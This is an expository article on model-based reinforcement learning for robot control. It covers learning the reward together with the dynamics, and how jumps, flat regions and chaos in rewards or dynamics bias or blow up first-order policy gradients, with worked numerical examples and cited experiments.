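# Learning the reward together with the dynamics in model-based reinforcement learning, and why some rewards are hard for policy search to optimise

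## What does a model-based learner need to know, and where does its reward come from?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, and it practises on those predictions as well as in the real environment. It therefore needs fewer real trials, which matters for a physical robot that wears out and cannot run faster than real time. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes a robotic grasping project that took about 800,000 grasps over two months. It contrasts this with PILCO, a model-based method from 2011 that learned to swing a pole upright on a moving cart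 from less than 20 seconds of interaction.

To practise on predictions, a model-based learner needs the next state and a reward for that state. Much of the literature focuses on predicting the state and takes the reward as given.

### An arm on a rail

Suppose an arm slides along a rail one metre long. It starts at the 0 cm mark and has to stop within 1 cm of a target at the 60 cm mark. The *state* $s$ is whatever the agent needs in order to predict what comes next, here the arm's position $x$ and velocity $v$. The *action* $a$ is the force the motor applies for the next tenth of a second. The *dynamics* are the rule $s' = f(s, a)$ that turns a state and an action into the next state. The rule $f$ depends on friction and the arm's weight, and the agent knows neither.

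A *policy* picks an action for every state. A simple one for the arm has two adjustable parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$a = \theta_1 (60 - x) - \theta_2 v$$

It pushes towards the target in proportion to the distance left and brakes in proportion to the speed. Running it for, say, 50 steps produces a trajectory, or *rollout*. The *reward function* $r(s, a)$ gives each step a number, and the *return* is the discounted sum of those numbers:

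$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Rollouts vary because the motor is noisy, so the agent seeks the parameters $\theta$ with the highest expected return $J(\theta)$, the average over possible rollouts. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

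All 50 steps count towards the return. An arm that shoots past the target collects the target's reward for a step or so, while an arm that stops there collects it on every remaining step. So a reward that depends only on position can still favour stopping at the target.

### The model-based loop

1. **Act.** The agent moves the arm with random forces, having nothing better to go on.
2. **Record.** It stores each state, the action it took and the state that followed, along with the reward if it received one.
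3. **Fit the model.** It trains a dynamics model $\hat f$ on the stored data, so that $\hat f(s, a)$ comes close to the recorded next state.
4. **Improve the policy inside the model.** It rolls the policy out in $\hat f$, adds up the reward of the predicted states, and changes $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to raise the total.
5. **Act again.** It runs the improved policy on the real arm, adds the new data to the old, and returns to step 3.

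In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) ran a loop like this on simulated walking and swimming robots. Their network predicted the change in state rather than the next state. Over a short time step the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a network that predicts it directly learns little about the action's effect. They trained the network to minimise the squared error of the predicted changes.

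Going back to the real arm in step 5 is essential because random forces mostly move the arm around its starting point, so the first model has almost no training data from near the 60 cm mark. As Murphy points out, a policy that trains in such a model can enter states for which the agent has no data and learn the wrong thing from unreliable predictions. Running the improved policy on the real arm collects data from the states it now reaches.

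Step 4 as written is *policy search*: the agent adjusts the parameters of a policy and keeps the result. Nagabandi and colleagues instead planned one action at a time. From the current state, their program drew many random action sequences, predicted where each would lead, and totalled the rewards. It then executed only the first action of the best sequence, observed the new state and planned again, a method called *model predictive control*. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by their search space, which is states and actions for planning and policy parameters for policy search.

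Planning is slow when the agent acts, but the agent can train its model on data without rewards and choose the reward afterwards. Nagabandi and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot. They trained its model on 700,000 time steps of data, collected without knowledge of the later navigation task, and the robot then walked through waypoints that a user set at run time. Policy search does most of its computation in advance, so a finished policy acts almost instantly, but a new reward requires a new search.

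The methods also differ in what they need to know about the reward. The random-sequence planner needs only the reward's value at each predicted state. PILCO also needs the reward's slope, because it follows a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues list among PILCO's limits that it works only if the reward function is known and differentiable.

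### Formula, measurement or judgement

Suppose first that the engineer writes the arm's reward as a formula in $x$. The program can then evaluate it at any position the dynamics model predicts, including positions the arm has never reached, and can compute its slope wherever the formula is smooth. Applying the formula at each step can also improve predictions of the total reward. *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the environment's own reward formula to every state predicted by dynamics models of a cart-pole and a reaching arm. The best of these models predicted the total reward more accurately than a neural network that predicted it directly from the starting state and the controller's settings.

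If the agent has no formula for the reward and instead gets a score from a sealed sensor on the rail after each action, it has scores only for states the arm has visited, not for states it merely predicts. To practise inside the dynamics model, it must first fit a *reward model* $\hat r$, a learned approximation of the reward function, to the recorded scores. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues include one model for the next state and one for the reward in their generic model-based algorithm, and observe that people who learn both usually use the same technique for each. A gradient-based search inside such a model follows the slope of $\hat r$, even where it differs from the slope of the true reward.

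Sometimes no sensor measures what matters either. If the engineer wants the arm to stop the way a careful operator would stop it, people have to supply the judgements. They may compare two rollouts, grade one, or demonstrate the movement. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, describes inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The reconstructed reward may differ from the one the expert had in mind, but the methods come with guarantees about how well the resulting policy performs.

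Errors in the dynamics model can also affect judgements about rollouts. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates the weights from yes-or-no preference labels. The paper analyses how errors in the dynamics model distort a trajectory's features and, through them, the estimated reward. Judgements also take more effort to collect than transitions, because each label needs a person's attention, while the arm produces a new transition every tenth of a second with almost no effort. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) assume that reward samples typically take more resources to collect than dynamics samples.

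### Why so many methods assumed the formula

Nagabandi and colleagues wrote that an agent that plans with a model must either know the reward function or estimate it from samples, and that "we assume access to the underlying reward function". The robotics survey of the following year found that most model-based policy search algorithms made the same assumption. One likely reason is convenience, since researchers test on simulators whose reward code they can read, and with the reward fixed they can attribute every failure to the dynamics model.

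Theoretical work still often assumes that the reward is known. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, do so "for ease of presentation" and discuss learning the reward and dynamics together near the end. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a known reward in its main proofs and a learned one in its experiments. *RENEW* (2026) mentions that world models, which are neural dynamics models that often work on a compressed internal state, may also predict rewards, but it covers only the dynamics. In practice, according to Timor and colleagues, state-of-the-art methods now train policies on rollouts that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores. Their examples are Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, two agents built around world models.

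Murphy, who also assumes a known reward in part of his treatment, calls learning it as well "trivial". As a remark about code this is fair, since it takes one more output on the network and one more term in the training loss. The consequences are less trivial. Timor and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in the learned one:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

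Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors that the reward model and the dynamics model make in a single step, anywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term multiplies the reward error by 100, so an error of 0.01 per step can shift the return by 1. The closest earlier analysis assumed the true reward, so it did not include this term. The factor $C$ grows with the steepness of the true reward, because a small error in predicted position changes the reward more where the reward is steep. If the reward has a jump, its steepness is unbounded and the bound gives no information.

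The inequality is more useful for identifying where errors enter than for estimating their size. It held in all 525 of the paper's numerical tests, but in the median test the bound was about 65 times the real gap. It also requires discounting to shrink errors faster than they grow along the rollout. The arm would fail that condition at $\gamma = 0.99$ with nearly any useful policy, because an error in its current position carries over in full to its next position.

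The word "anywhere" in the definition of $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ causes difficulty because the policy trains on predicted states during step 4, and some of those may not exist. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a dynamics model whose form cannot match the real environment may generate states for which the reward function is undefined. For example, a poor model of the arm might predict a position of 104 cm on a 100 cm rail. A reward formula in $x$ still returns a number there, sensible or not. A reward model trained on the sensor's scores has no data from that position and can only extrapolate.

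Policy improvement makes the effect of model errors worse because it favours behaviour with high predicted reward. Dann and colleagues describe a simulator that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Learning the reward model too adds a second set of errors that the policy can exploit.

### Three rewards for the arm

Write $d = x - 60$ for the arm's distance from the target in centimetres. Three candidate rewards are:

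- success or failure: $r = 1$ if $|d| \le 1$, and $0$ otherwise;
- quadratic distance: $r = -d^2$;
- saturating distance: $r = \exp\!\left(-d^2 / 2w^2\right)$, where the width $w$ sets how far from the target the reward stays noticeable.

| Distance from target | Success or failure | Quadratic | Saturating, $w$ = 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1 | −0.25 | 0.999 |
| 2 cm | 0 | −4 | 0.980 |
| 10 cm | 0 | −100 | 0.607 |
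| 60 cm (the start) | 0 | −3,600 | 0.000000015 |

Each of these is a good choice if the policy search can make progress with it and a high return means that the arm is doing what its designer wanted.

Kober and colleagues note that a learner must see the reward vary to make progress, because if every policy earns the same return, it has no basis for preferring one. Their example is a table tennis robot that is rewarded only for winning a match and may never win one in its working life. Rewarding the arm only for success is a milder case of such a *sparse reward*, one that is zero almost everywhere. Most settings of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ earn nothing, and the reward jumps at the edge of the tolerance, so a gradient-based search has no slope to follow. The saturating reward is smooth, but at the arm's starting point it is so flat that it provides hardly any more slope.

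Engineers therefore often replace the natural reward with one that is easier to optimise. Kober and colleagues report that for a robot learning to catch a ball in a cup, the workable reward was a distance with directional information added, rather than the obvious one of whether the ball was in the cup. Such substitutes can go wrong. In a ball-paddling task, rewarding the robot for bringing the ball close to a desired height creates many locally optimal solutions in which it just lifts the racket with the ball resting on it.

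The arm shows the same tension. Controller A always stops 2 cm from the target, just outside the tolerance. Controller B stops exactly on the target in half its runs and 30 cm short in the other half. Once the arm is at rest, B scores higher on success or failure, with an average of 0.5 per step against 0 for A. A scores higher on quadratic distance, with −4 against −450. A also ranks higher under the saturating reward with a width of 10 cm, by 0.98 to 0.51. With a width of 1 cm, B ranks higher, by 0.50 to 0.14, but the flat region then begins only a few centimetres from the target.

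## Why does a jump in the reward stop a gradient-based search?

The arm's success-or-failure reward jumps, but the expected return $J(\theta)$ still has a slope that a gradient-based search can follow. Motor noise makes the arm stop in slightly different places, so a small change in $\theta_1$ slightly changes how often it stops within the tolerance, and the average reward changes smoothly. The difficulty is in estimating this slope from a limited number of rollouts. The program can do so in two standard ways, and one of them fails when the reward jumps.

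### Two estimates of the same slope

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares the two estimates in a common setting. The agent adds noise to every action, $a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t) + w_t$, where $w_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The return of a rollout with noise $w$ is $R(\theta, w)$, and $J(\theta)$ is the average of this return over the noise.

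The *first-order gradient* holds the noise fixed, differentiates the return itself, and averages over $N$ rollouts:

$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta R(\theta, w^{i})$$

The program applies the chain rule backwards through every reward and every predicted transition, a procedure called backpropagation through time. For an arm whose reward depends only on its position $x$, one rollout gives

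$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r'(x_t)\, \frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial x_t / \partial \theta$ is how much the position changes with the policy parameters, and it comes from the dynamics model. The factor $r'(x_t)$ is the slope of the reward. Where that slope is zero, the product is zero, however accurate the dynamics model is.

The *zeroth-order gradient* uses only the value of the return:

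$$\hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R(\theta, w^{i}) - b}{\sigma^2} \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t^{i})}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} w_t^{i}$$

The estimator multiplies each rollout's return by the noise that produced it, so the policy moves towards perturbations that gave high returns. Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the return of a rollout without noise, reduces the variance of the estimate without changing its average.

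On smooth problems the first-order gradient is usually much less noisy than the zeroth-order gradient. For a single decision with reward $r = \theta + w$ and $\sigma = 1$, every first-order sample equals the true slope, 1. With the noise-free baseline, each zeroth-order sample is $w^2$, which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.41.

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over infinitely many rollouts equals the true slope. Suh and colleagues prove that the zeroth-order gradient is unbiased under mild conditions: the noise is normal, the policy is continuously differentiable in its parameters, and the dynamics and reward grow no faster than a polynomial. The dynamics and reward don't have to be continuous. For the first-order gradient, they also require a continuously differentiable reward and locally Lipschitz dynamics, meaning that within any small region the next state changes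 by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The dynamics can therefore have kinks but not jumps. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the reward $-|d|$ violates the reward condition because it has a kink at the target, but it causes no bias in a one-step problem.

"Unbiased" here refers to the slope inside the model. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the gap between the model and the real world is a separate problem.

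### A step reward in numbers

The simplest example with a jump has one decision and no dynamics. The agent picks a number $\theta$, noise $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ is added to it, and the reward is 1 if $\theta + w \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is at $\theta = -1$.

At $\theta = -1$, the policy succeeds when $w \ge 1$, which happens with probability 0.159, so its expected reward is 0.159. In general, $J(\theta) = \Phi(\theta)$, the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope is the normal density $\varphi(\theta)$, which is 0.242 at $\theta = -1$. Increasing $\theta$ raises the expected reward, which reaches 0.977 at $\theta = 2$.

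The **first-order** estimator averages the slope of the reward at sampled points $\theta + w$. The reward is flat on both sides of the step, so the slope is zero unless $\theta + w$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. Every sample is therefore 0, as are the average and variance for any number of samples, so the search stays at $-1$.

**Zeroth-order.** Without a baseline, each sample equals $w$ if $w \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is

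$$\int_1^\infty w\,\varphi(w)\,dw = \varphi(1) = 0.242,$$

which is the true slope. Its mean square is $\varphi(1) + 0.159 = 0.401$, so the variance is $0.401 - 0.242^2 = 0.342$ and the standard deviation about 0.58. An average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.058, which is easily enough to get the direction right.

The missing slope has a simple formula. If the reward jumps by $\Delta_k$ at the points $c_k$, and $p$ is the density of the noise, then

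$$J'(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r'(\theta + w)\big] + \sum_k \Delta_k\, p(c_k - \theta)$$

The first-order gradient estimates only the first term. In the example, that term is 0 and the jump accounts for all of the 0.242. The bias is the size of the jump times the density of noisy outcomes at the jump, so it is largest when the policy is close enough to the threshold for small changes to affect the expected reward.

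Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that step functions are differentiable almost everywhere. But the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a program that differentiates a step function gets a valid number with no information in it, and nothing in the software flags the error.

### Why a steep slope is little better

An obvious repair is to replace the step with a steep but continuous curve, such as the sigmoid

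$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets the width of the rise. This reward meets the conditions for an unbiased first-order gradient at any positive temperature. With $T = 0.01$ it climbs from 0.007 to 0.993 between $x = -0.05$ and $x = 0.05$, and its slope peaks at 25.

From $\theta = -1$, only about 2.4% of samples land within 0.05 of the centre, so a batch of 20 has none in that window about 61% of the time. The samples outside it have an average slope of about 0.003, against a true slope of 0.242. When a batch includes a sample from the centre, that sample alone adds $25/20 = 1.25$ to the average, about five times the true slope. The estimate is usually far too small and occasionally far too large, and these errors cancel on average.

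The standard deviation of a single first-order sample is now about 2.0, since its mean square is roughly $\varphi(1)/6T$. The first-order gradient would need about 12 times as many samples as the zeroth-order gradient for the same precision. The two are about equally noisy at a temperature near 0.1, and the first-order gradient gets noisier as the temperature falls below that.

High variance may not show up in the data. In a batch that misses the window, all 20 slopes are close to zero, so the measured variance is tiny and the estimate looks precise. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*, where with high probability the samples are close together but their average is far from the true mean. Onoda and colleagues give the example of a gradient that equals $G/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is always $G$, but its variance is $G^2(1/p - 1)$, which grows without bound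 as the rare event gets rarer. When a batch misses the rare event, an algorithm that gives more weight to the estimate with the lower measured variance will favour the wrong one.

A neural reward model fitted to a success sensor has the same problem. A standard network is continuous, so it cannot represent a true jump, but the more closely it fits the threshold, the steeper it has to be.

Suh and colleagues found that the bias can change where a search ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In one simulation, the task is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. The first-order search stalled where the reward was flat, while the zeroth-order search found the best throw. In another, a ball transfers angular momentum to a pivoting bar, but beyond a certain point it misses the bar. The first-order search followed the rising reward past that point and never recovered. They also trained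 a policy with 21 parameters to bounce balls off a paddle to a target over 200 time steps. The first-order search still missed many of the balls, while the zeroth-order search learned to return them.

Onoda and colleagues reran these experiments and confirmed the failures. They then tested whether bias was also the main obstacle on three standard simulated robots: a cart-pole, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". To make bias more likely, they raised the stiffness of ground contact tenfold for the ant and fiftyfold for the hopper. Variance was still the larger problem, and a method that controlled variance at each time step did well without any check for jumps. This is good evidence that bias from contact is less common in practice than the constructed examples suggest. It is only weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the test changed only the contact stiffness.

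### Four obstacles and where they come from

A jump is one of four features that can make a first-order search fail. Some of these features come from the reward, some from the dynamics and some from either. Rewriting the reward can remove only those that the reward causes.

| Obstacle | Cause in the reward | Cause in the dynamics | First-order gradient | Zeroth-order gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
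| Jump | A success threshold or one-off bonus | A ball that either clears a wall or hits it | Biased for any number of rollouts | Unbiased |
| Flat region | A reward that fades out far from the target | An arm pressed against its end stop | Zero or tiny | Tiny unless the noise reaches past the region |
| Steepness | A narrow sigmoid | Stiff contact between bodies | Unbiased, but noisy and prone to empirical bias | Noise does not depend on the slope |
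| Growth over long rollouts | None on its own | Unstable or chaotic motion | Variance can explode | Variance grows far more slowly |

In a flat region, unlike at a jump, the first-order gradient is correct but can be tiny. The saturating reward for the arm is an example. With a width of 10 cm, its slope is 0.061 per centimetre at 10 cm from the target and about 0.000000009 at the starting point, 60 cm away, which is nearly seven million times smaller. A step size large enough to get the arm moving would be far too large near the target.

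Steepness in the dynamics has the same effect as steepness in the reward, because the chain rule multiplies the two. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another and modelled the contact as a spring. The first-order search did better with a soft spring (stiffness 10), while the zeroth-order search did better with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000). Onoda and colleagues expected to find bias in the stiff case, but their results pointed to variance instead.

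The effect of an early action on a late state can grow over a long rollout because it is a product with one factor per time step. Over 30 steps, the product is about 190,000 if every factor is 1.5, and about one billionth if every factor is 0.5. In a chaotic system, where trajectories from nearly identical starting states eventually become unrelated, the sign of the product also varies from one rollout to the next.

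In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) named this "the curse of chaos". They used PILCO's task of swinging up a pole on a cart, with three-second episodes and ten decisions per second. Their dynamics model was a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. They shifted the policy parameters step by step in one fixed direction and measured the gradient's variance over 1,000 simulated rollouts. The variance of the first-order gradient was low at the starting point but about 400,000 times larger at the far end, where a search that followed the gradient would wander at random. They estimated that an accurate gradient there would take some 400 million rollouts.

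The reward cannot have caused the problem, because the cost in this experiment was smooth and had the same shape as the arm's saturating reward with the sign reversed. The expected return was smooth too. Parmas and colleagues checked this by comparing the zeroth-order gradient with the change in return over larger parameter shifts, and the two agreed. Their zeroth-order method uses the noise in the model's predicted states instead of noise in the actions, but it also never differentiates through the whole rollout.

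They then ran complete learning experiments, 100 times each, and the winner depended on the noise and the task:

| Task | First-order | Zeroth-order | PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, very low noise | 69% | 57% | 88% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 79% |
| Cart-pole, four times the noise variance | 58% | 94% | 70% |
| Unicycle balancing, low noise | 80% | 47% | 91% |

The figures are success rates, and the cart-pole rows use a cost based on the pole's angle. The zeroth-order gradient relies on variation between rollouts, so it did poorly when there was little noise. PILCO summarises the predicted states at each step as a single normal distribution, so it doesn't need sampled rollouts. This also smooths out the chaos, but the approximation got worse as the noise increased.

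Researchers have since made progress on exploding gradients. Lu and Chen (2026), in *VMimic*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate recorded human motion. They first tried SHAC, an established method that differentiates through short stretches of a rollout and uses a learned estimate of the return beyond them. Every run stopped within minutes because of exploding gradients. When they looked at individual samples, they found that the typical gradient had not changed. A single sample, with a gradient at least two billion times larger than the median, had triggered the stop.

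As a remedy, they clip the gradients, shrinking any sample's gradient that exceeds three times the batch median. With this and other changes, including a faster simulator, their method reached a normalised return of 0.866 in 5.3 minutes. PPO, a widely used zeroth-order method, reached 0.721 after six hours on the same simulator. Without clipping, every run of the final version collapsed. Lu and Chen also found that gradients through a learned world model grow with rollout length much as they do through the simulator, so replacing the simulator with a learned model does not avoid the problem.

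Clipping the gradient doesn't help at a jump or in a flat region, because the gradient there is zero and clipping leaves it at zero. The humanoid's reward is dense, so at nearly every moment it has a slope towards the reference motion. Lu and Chen caution that first-order methods may not help when the reward is seconds away.

### A gate bonus with no gradient

Drone racing is a practical case where the reward jumps but the dynamics are smooth. In *ABPT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly through four gates in order, as fast as possible. The reward has smooth terms for distance to the next gate, orientation, speed and rotation, plus a fixed bonus for passing a gate. The bonus is constant wherever it applies, so its derivative is zero and backpropagation through time optimises only the smooth terms. Those terms reward being near the gate, but their gradient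 does not favour going through it.

The amended method, also called ABPT, adds a learned *critic* $Q_\phi(s, a)$, a neural network that predicts the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $V_\phi(s)$ be the critic's average prediction over the policy's actions. ABPT maximises the mean of two estimates of the return:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\;\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k R(s_k) + \gamma^N V_\phi(s_N)}_{N\text{-step return}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_\phi(s_0)}_{0\text{-step return}}\;\right]$$

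In ABPT, the $N$-step return supplies the usual first-order gradient, which omits any bonus earned during those $N$ steps. The 0-step return is the critic's prediction from the starting state. The critic is trained by regression on the rewards the drone collected, including gate bonuses, which requires only the rewards' values, not their slopes. Because the critic is a differentiable network, ABPT can calculate how the prediction changes with the action, and that slope includes a learned approximation of the bonus's effect.

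Li and colleagues compared ABPT with plain backpropagation through time, SHAC and PPO, using five random seeds per method. In racing, plain backpropagation did worst and quickly settled into a poor local optimum. SHAC did somewhat better, because its value estimate at the end of each stretch captures some later bonuses, but it stayed well below PPO. ABPT learned about as fast as PPO and reached a higher final reward. It also reached the highest final reward in hovering, tracking and landing. The learning curves come from the group's own simulator, with its own implementations of SHAC and plain backpropagation, so they are better evidence for the ranking in racing than for the size of the differences.

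Landing also has a success bonus, yet plain backpropagation handled it well. The follow-up paper, *VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), explains why racing is different. In landing, the smooth terms are enough for the drone to learn to slow down and descend, and the bonus only marks a touchdown. In racing, the bonus is needed to stop the drone from hovering beside the gate. A jump does harm when the smooth part of the reward has a different optimum from the full reward.

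*VisFly-Lab* also tests each half of the amended objective by removing it. Removing the 0-step return lowered final performance in both landing and racing. Removing the $N$-step return hurt landing badly but made almost no difference in racing, which suggests that the racing policy learned mainly from the critic and gained little from differentiating through the physics.

Even with a perfect critic, a bonus earned within the $N$ steps enters only one of the two averaged terms, so the correction is partial by design. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ABPT may fail when non-differentiable rewards make up too much of the total, and they advise using smooth terms wherever possible. In the extreme case of a purely sparse reward, like the arm's success or failure, the first-order half contributes only through the critic's estimate at the end.

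### Methods that never differentiate the reward

A jump in the reward does not bias a method that uses only reward values. The best-known example is REINFORCE, also called the zeroth-order gradient, which makes actions with high returns more likely without using the reward's slope. PPO builds on the same idea and limits how far each update can move the policy. In the drone experiments, PPO's learning curves were smooth in all four tasks, with or without a bonus, although it needed more samples than the first-order methods when the reward was fully differentiable.

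Methods that learn to predict the reward of each action, and then choose the best one, avoid the derivative too. Jaeger and Geiger show this for image classification, where accuracy is a step function equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict that reward for each of ten labels and pick the label with the highest prediction. It classified 95.4% of validation images correctly, against 95.1% for the same network with the standard smooth loss. The training data made this task easier by giving the reward of all ten labels for every image, whereas a robot learns only the reward of the action it took.

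What limits zeroth-order methods is variance and lack of signal. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the zeroth-order gradient by

$$\frac{B_V^2\, B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{H m}{\sigma^2}$$

where $B_V$ is the largest possible return, $B_\pi$ bounds how strongly the actions respond to the parameters, $H$ is the number of time steps and $m$ the number of noise components per step. No derivative of the reward or the dynamics appears, so steepness and chaos cannot make the bound explode. Long rollouts and many action dimensions still raise it.

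Lack of signal is the harder problem for a sparse reward. If the agent in the step example is at $\theta = -3$ instead of $\theta = -1$, it succeeds in 0.135% of samples, and 87% of batches of 100 samples contain no success. Every reward in those batches is 0, so the zeroth-order estimate is 0, just like the first-order one. Unlike the first-order estimate, it improves with more samples, but getting the slope to within about 10% takes roughly 75,000 of them, compared with about 600 at $\theta = -1$.

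More noise also helps the search. With $\sigma = 3$ instead of 1, the agent at $\theta = -3$ succeeds 16% of the time and the slope rises from 0.004 to 0.081. But the search is then optimising a noisier policy. Even an arm aimed exactly at the target stops within the 1 cm tolerance in only 26% of its runs when its stopping position has a standard deviation of 3 cm, compared with 68% when the standard deviation is 1 cm.

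## How can a reward be written so that policy search can use it?

Averaging over uncertain predictions can turn a step in the reward into a slope, just as noise in the actions can. PILCO's dynamics model predicts a range of possible next states, and PILCO averages the reward over that range with a formula instead of sampled rollouts. Such a formula exists only for some rewards, so PILCO's users have to write the reward in a form that has one.

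### How PILCO averages the cost

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the method in full. Between runs on the real system, PILCO takes four steps:

1. **Fit.** PILCO trains one Gaussian process per state coordinate. The input is a recorded state and action, and the output is the change in that coordinate. The variance of the predictions is small near recorded data and large far from it.
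2. **Predict.** Starting from a normal distribution over the initial state, PILCO predicts a distribution for every later time step. A normal distribution pushed through a curved function stops being normal. PILCO therefore works out the mean and covariance of the result and carries on with the normal distribution that has them. The name for this is *moment matching*.
3. **Score.** It computes the expected cost at each time step and adds these up.
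4. **Differentiate.** It applies the chain rule to the means and covariances, and passes the gradient to a standard optimiser.

If the predicted state at time $t$ has mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, the gradient of the expected cost $\mathcal{E}_t$ at that step is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_t}{\partial \mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_t}{\partial \Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}$$

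For this to work, the average of the cost over a normal distribution must have a closed form that is differentiable in the mean and covariance. Deisenroth and colleagues give polynomials and mixtures of Gaussians as examples of such costs.

The condition applies to the *expected* cost, so it is slightly looser than the usual summary that PILCO needs a differentiable reward. The arm's success-or-failure reward meets the condition because its expected value is smooth in $\mu$ and $s$, the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distance from the target. The expected reward is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{1-\mu}{s}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{-1-\mu}{s}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

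The expected reward is harder to compute when the reward depends on a second coordinate. If success also requires a speed below 1 cm per second, the program must integrate a correlated two-dimensional normal distribution over a rectangle, which has no closed form in general. The same is true of most rules with several if-clauses and of a score computed from a camera image. If the reward comes from a sealed sensor, the program has no formula to integrate.

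Even so, Deisenroth and colleagues were able to use a single cost shape, based only on distance from the target, for all their main tasks. A simulated unicycle with 12 state coordinates learned to balance in about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of data, and stayed up in about 93% of test runs. A robot arm priced at about $370 learned to stack foam blocks from 230 seconds of data.

### What the saturating cost gains from uncertainty

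That single shape is the *saturating cost*:

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

It equals one minus the arm's saturating reward, with $\sigma_c$ in place of the width $w$. For one coordinate with its target at 0 and a predicted state with mean $\mu$ and variance $S$, the expected reward (one minus the expected cost) is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+S}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma_c^2+S)}\right)$$

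Averaging a bell curve over a normal distribution gives a lower, wider bell curve. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma_c^2+S}\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

Take a mean of 1 and a cost width of 0.25, so that the prediction is four widths from the target:

| Variance of the prediction | Expected reward | Slope towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
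| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.29 |

Raising the variance from 0.01 to 0.25 makes the slope about 22 times steeper, because part of the wider distribution reaches the region where the reward changes.

The slope of the expected cost is the same expression with the sign reversed, $(1-\mathbb{E}[c])\,\mu/(\sigma_c^2+S)$. The 2015 article prints $-\mathbb{E}[c]$ instead of $1-\mathbb{E}[c]$. With a variance of 0.01, the printed version gives about −13.8 instead of 0.013, and a search that followed it would move away from the target. The printed formula is right for the reward if $\mathbb{E}[c]$ stands for the expected reward, so this is probably a slip in notation. The successful experiments suggest that the code was correct.

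At the arm's starting point, the saturating reward with a width of 10 cm is almost flat. If the model's prediction has a standard deviation of 30 cm, the slope of the expected reward there is 0.003 per centimetre, about 340,000 times steeper than without uncertainty.

Uncertainty also affects where the policy goes. The derivative with respect to the variance is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial S} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{2(\sigma_c^2+S)}\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma_c^2+S}-1\right)$$

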